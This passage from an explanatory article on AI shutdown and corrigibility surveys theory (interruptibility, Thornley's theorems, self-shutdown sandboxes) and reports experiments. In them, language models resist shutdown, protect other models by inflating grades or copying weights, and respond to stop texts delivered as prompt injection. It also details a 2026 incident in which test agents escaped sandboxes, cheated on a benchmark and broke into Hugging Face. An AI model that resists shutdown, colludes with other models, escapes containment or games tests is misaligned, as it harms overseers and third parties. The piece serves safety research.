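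The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Armstrong was a research associate, compared the result with an earlier idea called *utility indifference*. According to MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), utility indifference aims at systems that do not mind people changing their goals, whereas safe interruptibility concerns people overriding a system's everyday actions. Only utility indifference is meant for an agent that plans around a stop it has never experienced. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, notes that safe interruptibility changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help if an agent foresees its first one. Orseau and Armstrong left announced stops, such as one at 2 am every night, for later work. Before such a stop, the agent should bring its tasks to a good stopping point, which it can't do if it has learned to act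 as though no stop will come.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied agents that foresee a shutdown. He wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise does its job well. His theorems suggest that these requirements conflict for agents that are rational in the usual sense.

In the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone or make a press less or more likely. It will try to prevent a press if it prefers the unpressed outcome, and to cause one if it prefers the pressed outcome. Suppose the unpressed outcome is worth 10 to the agent, the pressed outcome is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent does nothing. Doing nothing then has an expected value of 7. Cutting the chance to 10 percent raises this to 9.4, and raising the chance to 90 percent lowers it to 4.6.

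The theorem needs six conditions, which Thorstad sets out:

1. The agent's preference between two options stays the same when other options become available.
2. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It likes a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. It does not care if chance shifts between outcomes it finds equally good.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and reasoning backwards.
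6. It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

The theorem would not apply to an agent that found the two outcomes exactly equal. But according to a summary by Benavoli and colleagues, Thornley also showed that a useful agent will often prefer one or the other. To do its job well, it has to notice small differences between outcomes, so exact ties will be rare. He also observed that an agent that plans over time may accept a worse result now to control the button later.

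Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent would rather finish four tasks in a one-hour run than three. It would have no preference between three tasks in a one-hour run and eight in a two-hour run, and it would still have none if the first option improved to four tasks. If it had found the original options equally good, that improvement would have broken the tie. Shutdown changes the length of a run, so the agent would have no reason to do its task less well in order to make shutdown come sooner or later.

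Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents along these lines, as Thorstad reports. The agents moved around a grid, collected coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. They learned to choose the available lengths about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that this behaviour lowers performance. If a short game offers one coin and a long one 100, an ordinary agent always prolongs the game and gets 100, while a neutral one prolongs it half the time and averages 50.5. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss, but how much it matters depends on what prolonging a run involves. The design is meant to make an agent forgo coins it could get only by overriding its overseer, but a delivery robot that recharged its battery only half the time would be a poor product.

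Thorstad also disputes the sixth condition, arguing that an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting from the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. As in the off-switch game, the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. An agent that cares what people want will also care whether it tampered with the button after being asked to stop.

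This answers the theorem only for agents that give such requests enough weight. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still avoid causing a catastrophe when emphatically warned. His dog sometimes disobeys him, he writes, but "will not eat me." The reply has some force against predictions of human extinction, but much less against ordinary failures. A database agent that is not indifferent to human survival could still ignore a request to stop because its job is nearly finished.

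Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind, concerns situations that an agent never met in training. It assumes that training is equally likely to have produced any set of goals that fits the behaviour it rewarded. Suppose that in a new situation the agent can choose between shutdown and nine other states that it could keep returning to. If a set of goals favours shutdown, swapping the rewards for shutdown and any one of the nine states gives an equally likely set that favours that state, at least if the agent cares enough about the distant future. So the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most one in ten. Thorstad rejects the assumption, because modern AI systems generalise from what they have learned. A model that declines to steal a garden snake will probably decline to steal an albino one, even if it never met an albino snake in training.

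### Ranking the stop above the task

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different remedy: giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. Adding a finite bonus for obedience to the agent's score would not ensure that it obeys, because the value of other tasks could exceed the bonus. If the bonus is 100 and each finished task is worth 10, an agent that could finish 11 more tasks by ignoring the instruction would gain 110 and lose only 100. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would outweigh everything else, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

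One proposed solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, which works like alphabetical order. The agent first compares two options by whether they follow the shutdown instruction, and considers task performance only to break ties. If each option is written as a pair, with 1 or 0 for following the instruction or not, then a score for the task, (1, 5) beats (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 6) beats (1, 5). Following the instruction means shutting down when told to and staying on when told to, so the agent has no reason to cause its own shutdown either.

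They recommend building this ranking into the agent instead of leaving it to learn the ranking from people's choices. If the training examples omit what the person had asked for, the agent learns only whether people wanted a shutdown more often than not, and applies that to everyone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) similarly criticises common training methods, which combine all of an agent's norms into one learned score and so cannot guarantee that obeying the off switch will outweigh the task.

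Strict priorities are hard to apply under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues note that an absolute rule against killing could stop a robot from driving at all, since any car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider "shut down when told" a much clearer rule, provided that the surroundings can cope with the shutdown, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But in their model, the person has already decided whether to shut the agent down. An agent that could influence this decision might leave a fault out of its progress report, never receive the instruction, and so never disobey it. The rule would also have to cover any helpers the agent creates, a condition that *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* lists separately. Benavoli and colleagues leave how to build strict priorities into a real system to future work.

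### An agent that tries to shut itself down

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its second. An agent too weak to reach the off switch would do the work, while one strong enough to be dangerous would reach the switch and turn itself off. Thornley's requirements rule this out because his agent must not cause its own shutdown, but in Conitzer's design self-shutdown is the safety device. It doesn't depend on an overseer noticing a fault or deciding anything, so in principle it could happen as quickly as the agent can act.

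The agent would work inside two nested *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a program can reach, with the off switch between them. Developers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one weak enough that any worrying ability would let the agent escape it. For example, they could set up a public web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it. An agent that gained free access to the internet, or learned to talk people into visiting pages, could then achieve its main goal of being shut down at once.

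Conitzer shows that nobody would ever build a dangerous AI if four conditions held for every dangerous level of ability:

1. Some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers finish testing an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That AI escapes and presses the switch immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong" and explains how each could fail. Developers may overlook a dangerous ability, or abilities may jump past the level they meant to test. The AI may finish its other work first, or create further AIs to make sure it stays off. Under some decision theories, it might delay to help similar AIs shut down, because its helpfulness would be evidence that they would help it. After a shutdown, developers may just strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on.

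The AI might also work for years before finding the switch, and by then people might depend on it. Conitzer therefore prefers escape puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never. He presents the scheme as an addition to other safety methods.

### Three ways to gain from anticipation

An agent that knows a stop is coming may gain by preventing it, hastening it, or changing what it does beforehand, depending on the kind of stop.

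| Stop | Main possible gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges the work | Prevention | Leaving a fault out of a progress report |
| A signal or credential lapses | Prevention | Forging a heartbeat or creating a permanent password |
| A stop ends an unwelcome job | Hastening | Using up a write cap on purpose |
| A deadline or budget runs out | Acting first | Installing code before testing it |

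Prevention is worthwhile if

(reduction in the chance of a stop) × (value of running − value of being stopped) > cost of interfering.

In the earlier button example, the agent values running 6 more than being stopped. Tampering cuts the chance of a press by 40 percentage points, so the agent gains 2.4 on average. If the difficulty of tampering subtracts 3 from that gain, because the heartbeat is signed and the gateway runs on another machine, the agent does better to leave the stop alone. Better security can therefore deter an agent whose goals favour resistance, if the agent estimates the difficulty correctly.

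An uncertain agent has a further reason to accept a person's decision, because it can learn something about *u* from that decision. In the off-switch game, it learns nothing about *u* when a five-minute token expires, since the token runs out whether the work is good or bad. If the overseer explains why a renewal was refused, the agent can again learn from the stop.

An agent has an incentive to hasten its own shutdown when stopping scores better than continuing. Suppose an agent loses points for mistakes, expects to score −2 on a difficult job and gets 0 if a safety limit halts it. Its best move is to trigger the limit. That may be harmless in an office, but not if the agent is running the refrigeration in a vaccine store. A company can weaken the incentive by letting the agent hand a job back to a person without penalty.

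An agent can gain by acting before a stop even if it has no influence over the stop. The agent in the earlier example has three minutes left and code that needs four minutes of tests. Suppose working code is worth 10, broken code is worth −20, and the untested code has an 80 percent chance of working. Installing it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is better than the 0 from leaving the job unfinished. An agent with Thornley's preferences could make the same choice, because it still tries to make the best use of the time it has. So could an agent that ranks shutdown instructions above everything else, because hurrying before an instruction arrives doesn't disobey it. Where many agents or traders share a limit, as in China in 2016, acting first can also make the stop come sooner.

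Saving the agent's progress can remove this incentive, as it can with a budget. If the agent could run the tests the next morning and still achieve a result worth 9, waiting would be worth 5 more than installing the untested code.

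## Experiments in which language models faced a shutdown

Researchers have given language models a task, announced a shutdown partway through, and counted how often the models let it happen. They test behaviour because nobody can tell from inspecting a model how it ranks being stopped against finishing its work. The results range from never to nearly always, depending on the model and the wording of its instructions.

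### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

The best-known study is *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour. They gave thirteen models simple maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a notice that fetching the next problem would trigger a shutdown. If a model got around the shutdown and answered later problems, the researchers counted the run as *shutdown resistance*.

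Thorstad recounts that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when a clearer version told it to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2 percent only when the message said that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

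Models resisted shutdown more often when researchers moved the shutdown instruction to the *system prompt*, where developers put standing instructions that should outrank anything a user writes. The move should have made the models more obedient, and the researchers could not explain why it didn't. Across more than 100,000 trials, the highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97 percent.

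Thorstad thinks people have read too much into these figures. The study used one task, in which nothing significant was at stake, and most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from a single model. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Even so, an overseer may discover only in an emergency that the instructions were not worded strongly enough.

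### Three explanations

Self-preservation is the most alarming explanation, and theories about why an agent might avoid shutdown make it seem plausible. A second possibility is that training has rewarded models for finishing tasks, so they treat a shutdown as an obstacle. The third is confusion, since the models were told both to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that made this impossible, and it may have been unclear which instruction took priority.

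Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested the third explanation on its own version of the task. It told the models that the shutdown took precedence and that to comply they should keep fetching problems as before. All three models tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, stopped resisting. They still did not resist when told they would be wiped and replaced by a better model, the case in which a model trying to survive should have resisted most. They also complied every time when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers.

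BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication from a one-week project. With the shutdown instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of Palisade's 1,000 runs. The gap could easily be due to chance. With Google DeepMind's wording, it resisted in none of another 100 runs. A model that resisted 3 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of never resisting in 100 runs, so this result cannot rule out occasional resistance.

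One of Palisade's own tests gave evidence for the opposite view. When the researchers warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, every model they tested resisted shutdown more. But the researchers thought the models had probably recognised such a dramatic warning as fiction, and a model playing a character may resist because characters in stories do.

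Confusion is hard to separate from the effects of training, because a model trained to finish tasks will tend to resolve an unclear instruction in favour of finishing. Confusion alone does not explain Grok 4's 67 percent, since that instruction said what to do about the unfinished task. Ladish says that he and Neel Nanda of the Google DeepMind team agree that something like a drive to complete the task explains much more of the behaviour than a wish to survive. That seems the best reading of the evidence from this experiment. It suggests that a company can reduce resistance by stating the order of priorities, but also that the problem may return wherever someone forgets to state it.

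### Newer models and signed requests

An agent that ignores a request to stop may have a good reason, because the request could come from an attacker. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) gave models a way to check. It inserted a request to stop at different points in recorded coding sessions and examined what the model did next. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first use a separate program to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature. Combining seven models, 150 tasks or sessions, six kinds of request and ten positions gave 63,000 tests.

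The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. For the tests in the last column, the researchers hid a false stop order in a file or query result that the agent had to read, so stopping was a mistake.

| Model | Did not stop, could check the signature | Did not stop, had no way to check | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
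| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, a model that readily stops for its operator tends to stop for an impostor too. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the false orders, but also almost a quarter of the real ones. When it could check signatures, it obeyed every real order. For most of these models, signed stop requests work much better than unsigned ones.

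Models sometimes kept working after verifying the signature on a request to stop. In the sessions recorded from real developers' work, these cases made up 61 percent of the failures to stop. Some models said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. On one set of coding tasks, DeepSeek's failure rate rose from 1.6 percent at the start of a session to 6.1 percent at the end.

Some models also hurried when they saw a limit coming, as traders did in China. One of the six requests said that the agent had used 95 percent of its token budget and must stop immediately. Kimi K3 responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the runs without signatures, this request failed more often than any other, in 31 percent of cases on Terminal-Bench 2. An order from a human overseer failed in 3 percent. Overseers who want an agent to stop should therefore probably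 not mention the budget.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in November, reports a much higher figure for the August version of DeepSeek's model, which resisted shutdown in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but had no say in the findings. In this assessment the model could interfere with the shutdown itself, while Biyani and colleagues recorded only its response to a request, so the rates are not comparable. The 40 percent figure matters as much as the 12 percent figure because anyone can download the model and run it without guardrails.

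The model also often recognised Concordia's shutdown test as a test, so Concordia AI advises caution. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might treat the shutdown as a puzzle it is supposed to solve. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate how much the transcripts from their study looked like tests. The benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher out of 1. The developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use. In the developers' sessions, four of the seven models always stopped, and the worst, Qwen, failed to stop 6.1 percent of the time. Neither study covered the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

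### Models that protect other models

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses. A model working for a fictional company had to grade a second model or manage the server that held the second model's weights. Documents in the environment showed that doing the job faithfully would lead to the second model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to prevent this, and it had to depart from its task to do so, so a drive to finish the task cannot explain the results.

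All seven models tested sometimes tried to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its grades. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with in 99.7 percent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights to another server in up to 97 percent of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and refused to do the work. Some models also treated their own shutdown differently when they knew of another model. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in an average of 31 percent of trials when it knew of another model, and in 1 percent when it did not.

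The dispute over these results is about prompts. In March 2026, shortly before the study appeared, another Google DeepMind team reported that earlier cases of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Without that language the behaviour almost vanished, and companies hardly ever use such language. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Kahn that her prompts did not stress the goal's importance. That answers the objection, but a prompt can steer a model in other ways. Telling it that a trusted partner is about to be shut down may be enough to suggest a story in which a loyal colleague steps in.

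Song's team does not know the cause. Its paper lists several possibilities, including role-playing, imitation of human behaviour, and safety training that has taught models to avoid harm too broadly. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". The team also ran the server scenario in two ordinary software tools for building agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still copied the weights frequently. The effect therefore does not depend on one artificial test environment, though the scenario itself was still invented.

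Whatever the cause, the result matters for any company that uses one AI model to supervise another. Suppose a model reviews the database agent's work every half hour and decides whether to renew its access. If the model knows that a bad review will shut the agent down, it may write a more favourable one. A counter that blocks the 201st write works the same way whatever happens to the agent. Where the job needs judgment, the company could ask the reviewing model only whether each change is correct, without mentioning the consequences, and use a simple program to renew or end access based on the answers.

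### Text that makes an agent stop

A website owner cannot stop a stranger's AI agent through its gateway, credentials or chips, but can put text on the pages the agent reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces KillBench, a benchmark that tests whether such text can halt an agent in the middle of a harmful task. The text is in place before the agent arrives, so nobody has to notice the agent or decide whether to stop it.

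The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data, and put a stop text on the second page each agent visited. They tried four kinds of text: a blunt command to stop, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of characters optimised against a different model, and AutoGuard, a text chosen by an automated search. A trial counted as a success only if the agent stopped as soon as it encountered the text, before taking any harmful action.

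The success rate excludes runs in which the agent refused the job before reaching the text. For example, if 20 of 100 agents refuse at the outset and 40 halt when they reach the text, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50 percent. The table shows the average over 13 combinations of model and set-up, and how a harmless agent running on GPT-5.2 responded to the same text.

| Text on the page | Harmful agents halted | Harmless tasks completed |
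|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Blunt command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |

The results behind these averages varied widely. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of agents that ran on Grok 4.3 and could see images. Averaged over all four texts, the rate was 46 percent for GPT-5.2 and 9 percent for Google's Gemma 4. GPT-5.2's figure may overstate the texts' effect, because the model abandoned 62 percent of the harmful jobs at some point even with no text on the page.

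The method fails most often against the people it is meant to stop, who can easily tell their agents to ignore such messages. When an agent's system prompt included that instruction, AutoGuard's success rate fell to 16 percent and the blunt command's to 8 percent. On a model with its safety training removed, the legal notice almost never worked, though AutoGuard still worked 39 percent of the time.

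These rates apply only if the agent reads the text. It may skip the page, cut the text off or look only at a screenshot. If half of all harmful agents read the text and 47 percent of those halt, the owner stops fewer than one in four. Lee and colleagues suggest putting the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads, so that it disrupts fewer harmless agents. A website could also refuse bulk downloads to anyone without permission, which works even on agents that cannot or will not read the text.

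This kind of stop conflicts with ordinary security. A stop text is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads. Attackers use prompt injections to take control of agents, so developers try to make their agents ignore them. The better they succeed, the less effective a stop text will be. The false orders that halted Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26 of 32 cases also reached it through material it read.

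### Asking an agent and cutting it off

A *cooperative stop* works only if the model complies. An *enforced stop* works at a point the model has no access to, such as a gateway on another machine, a database that rejects its token, or a power switch. Palisade's shutdown was cooperative in effect, since the models could interfere with it. The requests that Biyani and colleagues sent and the texts in KillBench are also cooperative. The ShutdownMod tests on benchmark tasks combined a request with an enforced stop. The researchers blocked every command the models tried to run after the request, so a model that refused to stop scored badly but its commands had no effect.

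Small rates of refusal add up across a fleet. If an overseer asks 40 database agents to stop and each has a 0.3 percent chance of carrying on, all 40 will stop about 89 percent of the time. If each has an 11.7 percent chance, all 40 will stop less than 1 percent of the time, and four or five will typically still be running. These figures assume the agents act independently, but copies of one model doing the same job may all stop or all carry on.

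A cooperative stop can also be slow, even when the model complies, because the model processes the request only when it next takes in new text. If it has just started a script that overwrites ten records a second for ten minutes, the script may spoil 6,000 records before the model processes the request. A gateway that relays each write can refuse the next one.

Asking the agent to stop is still worthwhile, because an agent that cooperates can undo a half-finished change and leave its work in order. The overseer could send a signed request and have the gateway block the agent ten seconds later, whatever it replies. At ten writes a second, the agent could write at most 100 more records before the block.

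None of these experiments measured how well an enforced stop holds against a model that tries to get past it. Biyani and colleagues point out that they tested only what happens once a shutdown request arrives. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. All the goals in their tests came from the instructions, so the clearer wording that worked on the maths problems might have no effect on a goal a model learned in training.

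## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen the first signs in May. Both companies published detailed timelines, which show how long people took to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agents.

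The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public in a more restricted form, also took part.

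The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that they were trying to steal the test's solutions from its servers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read online that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

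### Warnings in May and June

On 12 May an agent in a training run, looking for a missing file, left a note for other agents on a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way onto the internet.

An internal team noticed both things around that time, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how the agents were using the message board. The May sighting did not complete the detection stage, because the people responsible for stopping the agents had not heard about it.

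On Saturday 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board. This time the alert had reached the right people and they understood much of it, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and they let the agents continue.

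A week later the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. A rebuilt version was running by 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC), and the cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents were on the internet again.

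Clearing the message board and repairing one flaw interrupted the agents but did not remove their reason for looking outside. They returned to the same kind of test, with tasks no model had solved, and found another flaw.

### The break-in

On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. At 04:38 the next morning, a Saturday, agents got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose more credentials, which they shared on the message board 26 minutes later. By 16:07 they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

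Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts were given too low a priority for anyone to connect them in time. The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14, more than 57 hours after secrets leaked from the first server.

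Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's own network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and took control of a host machine. One agent solved its assigned task at 17:34. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool.

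On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

### Who stopped what

| Date | Who acted | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Nothing |
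| 5 July | OpenAI's responders | The shared service and the agents' credentials |
| 13 July | Hugging Face's security team | The agents' access to its network |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | Active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI's responders | New ExploitGym runs and most outside connections |
| By 23 July | OpenAI | All known work using the research model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Remaining training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
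| 29 July | OpenAI | One little-used version of the model that the earlier shutdown had missed |

The stopping time at OpenAI depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI first acted against the runs under six hours after the alert on 19 July, 22 days after the alert on 27 June, and nearly eight weeks after the first unauthorised internet access in May.

The hazard time was also long. After the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, they took just over three days to obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server, which was enough time for a person to stop them. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so even a slow procedure would have been fast enough if it had ended in a decision to stop.

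The version that OpenAI found on 29 July also shows that shutting down a model used in many places requires a complete list of those places. OpenAI says it is building tools to find and halt test runs across the company by type of agent, type of work or test. Without such tools, the last part of a shutdown can take longer than the first alert and the decision combined.

OpenAI describes no case of an agent resisting its own shutdown. Some agents tampered with their outputs to hide cheating from the automated grader, but the attempts OpenAI observed did not alter the logs its monitors read. The delays occurred mainly because people did not know what was happening or did not think it was serious enough to stop.

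### A pause unless the alert is false

OpenAI changed its procedure in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these steps:

1. Small detection programs check the model's internal activity each time it produces a token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
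2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
3. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step makes uncertainty enough reason to pause a run, whereas the run on 27 June continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. Staff would also have been expected to pause that run if the system had classed the alert as severe, because they had already confirmed that the alert was real.

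Under the rule, a test run still continues until someone stops it, so OpenAI is working on software that would end the run if the people it pages do not respond within a short time.

| After a severe alert | June 2026 | August rule | With the planned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff show that it is false | Run continues | Run continues | Run continues |
| Staff cannot tell | Run continues unless they choose to stop it | Staff should pause it | Staff should pause it |
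| Nobody responds | Run continues | Run continues | Software ends the run |

Only the planned software would make the page a form of permission to continue. The difference matters at weekends, when both the June and 19 July alerts arrived. Hugging Face has also changed its system so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

If OpenAI takes the full 30 minutes to issue the alert and staff take another 30 to investigate, the agent can run for an hour after the system first surfaces the problem. That hour excludes the time the system needs to recognise the problem and the time needed to carry out the pause. The alert can also take longer than 30 minutes, because that figure is a target.

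The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in time. Currently, a person has to stop it. OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a person and the second half-hour.

### What an hour allows

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts 17,613 recorded actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is about 107.8 hours, so

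17,613 ÷ 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour.

The pace was uneven. According to noze, 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July, about 320 an hour. An hour's delay would have allowed 160 to 320 more actions, and more than that during the busiest hours. The count includes preparations on other companies' systems. Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, so the true number may be higher.

Even at 320 actions an hour, the agents took one about every 11 seconds, much slower than the hypothetical database agent's ten writes a second. But the number of actions is a poor measure of how serious they were. The secrets appeared on the message board 26 minutes after they were first disclosed, which is less than half the time the new procedure takes.

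Under the new rule, if staff had treated the 12:03 alert on 19 July as severe and could not clear it, they would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. An hour-long procedure is useful when an agent needs several hours to do serious harm, as it did that Sunday, but it would be far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

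### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left time for both half-hours and a long discussion of the alert.

The claim is plausible, because the agents often described what they were doing in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized". An attack is easier to detect from such text than from network traffic alone. OpenAI already had monitors that read the chain of thought but was not running them on these tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the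 Hugging Face breach*.

Caution is warranted because OpenAI judged the monitors against an incident it had already studied, and it had used that hindsight to improve its retrospective searches for the same behaviour. A new kind of misbehaviour may be harder to detect. Also, a page to staff does not stop anything by itself, and OpenAI's staff had already received one useful alert in June.

The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it covers (*inference* means running a model, as opposed to training it). The percentage applies only to the monitored work, although The Next Web calls it "a fifth of the machine". OpenAI has not said how much of its total computing is monitored. If monitored inference made up 30 percent of the total, the monitoring would add 6 percent to the total.

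OpenAI requires the monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers all tool use. The cost of monitoring has to be weighed against the cost of a late stop. Experts told Forlini that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and did not restart its large postponed run until 28 August.

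### What the five designs might have changed

Neither company's account compares the incident with the designs used in other industries, so what each design would have changed has to be inferred from the timelines.

A plain heartbeat would probably have made no difference, because the trouble did not begin with a lost connection between the agents and their overseers. A renewal that a person had to approve every half hour might have helped. The agents took most of 13 hours on a Saturday night to spread through Hugging Face's systems, which is about 25 renewals. If nobody had been at work to approve them, the agents would have stopped. If someone had been at work, the result would have depended on what that person looked at and knew, since on 27 June staff investigated a run and still allowed it to continue.

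The approval would also have needed a signature that agents could not forge. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

OpenAI's sandboxes already had an interlock that blocked direct access to the internet. But the agents could reach a shared service that had its own connection, much as a spare cable could have bypassed the breakers at Salem. Without that service or its connection, the agents probably could not have broken in this way. OpenAI has since removed the service from these sandboxes and added a second, independent layer of network controls. The second layer matters because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, so the first may fail again.

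Tighter permissions at Hugging Face would have limited the damage even after the agents got in. According to noze, a configuration mistake gave one shared account administrator rights over several groups of servers. The agents gained all of those rights when they stole the account's credential.

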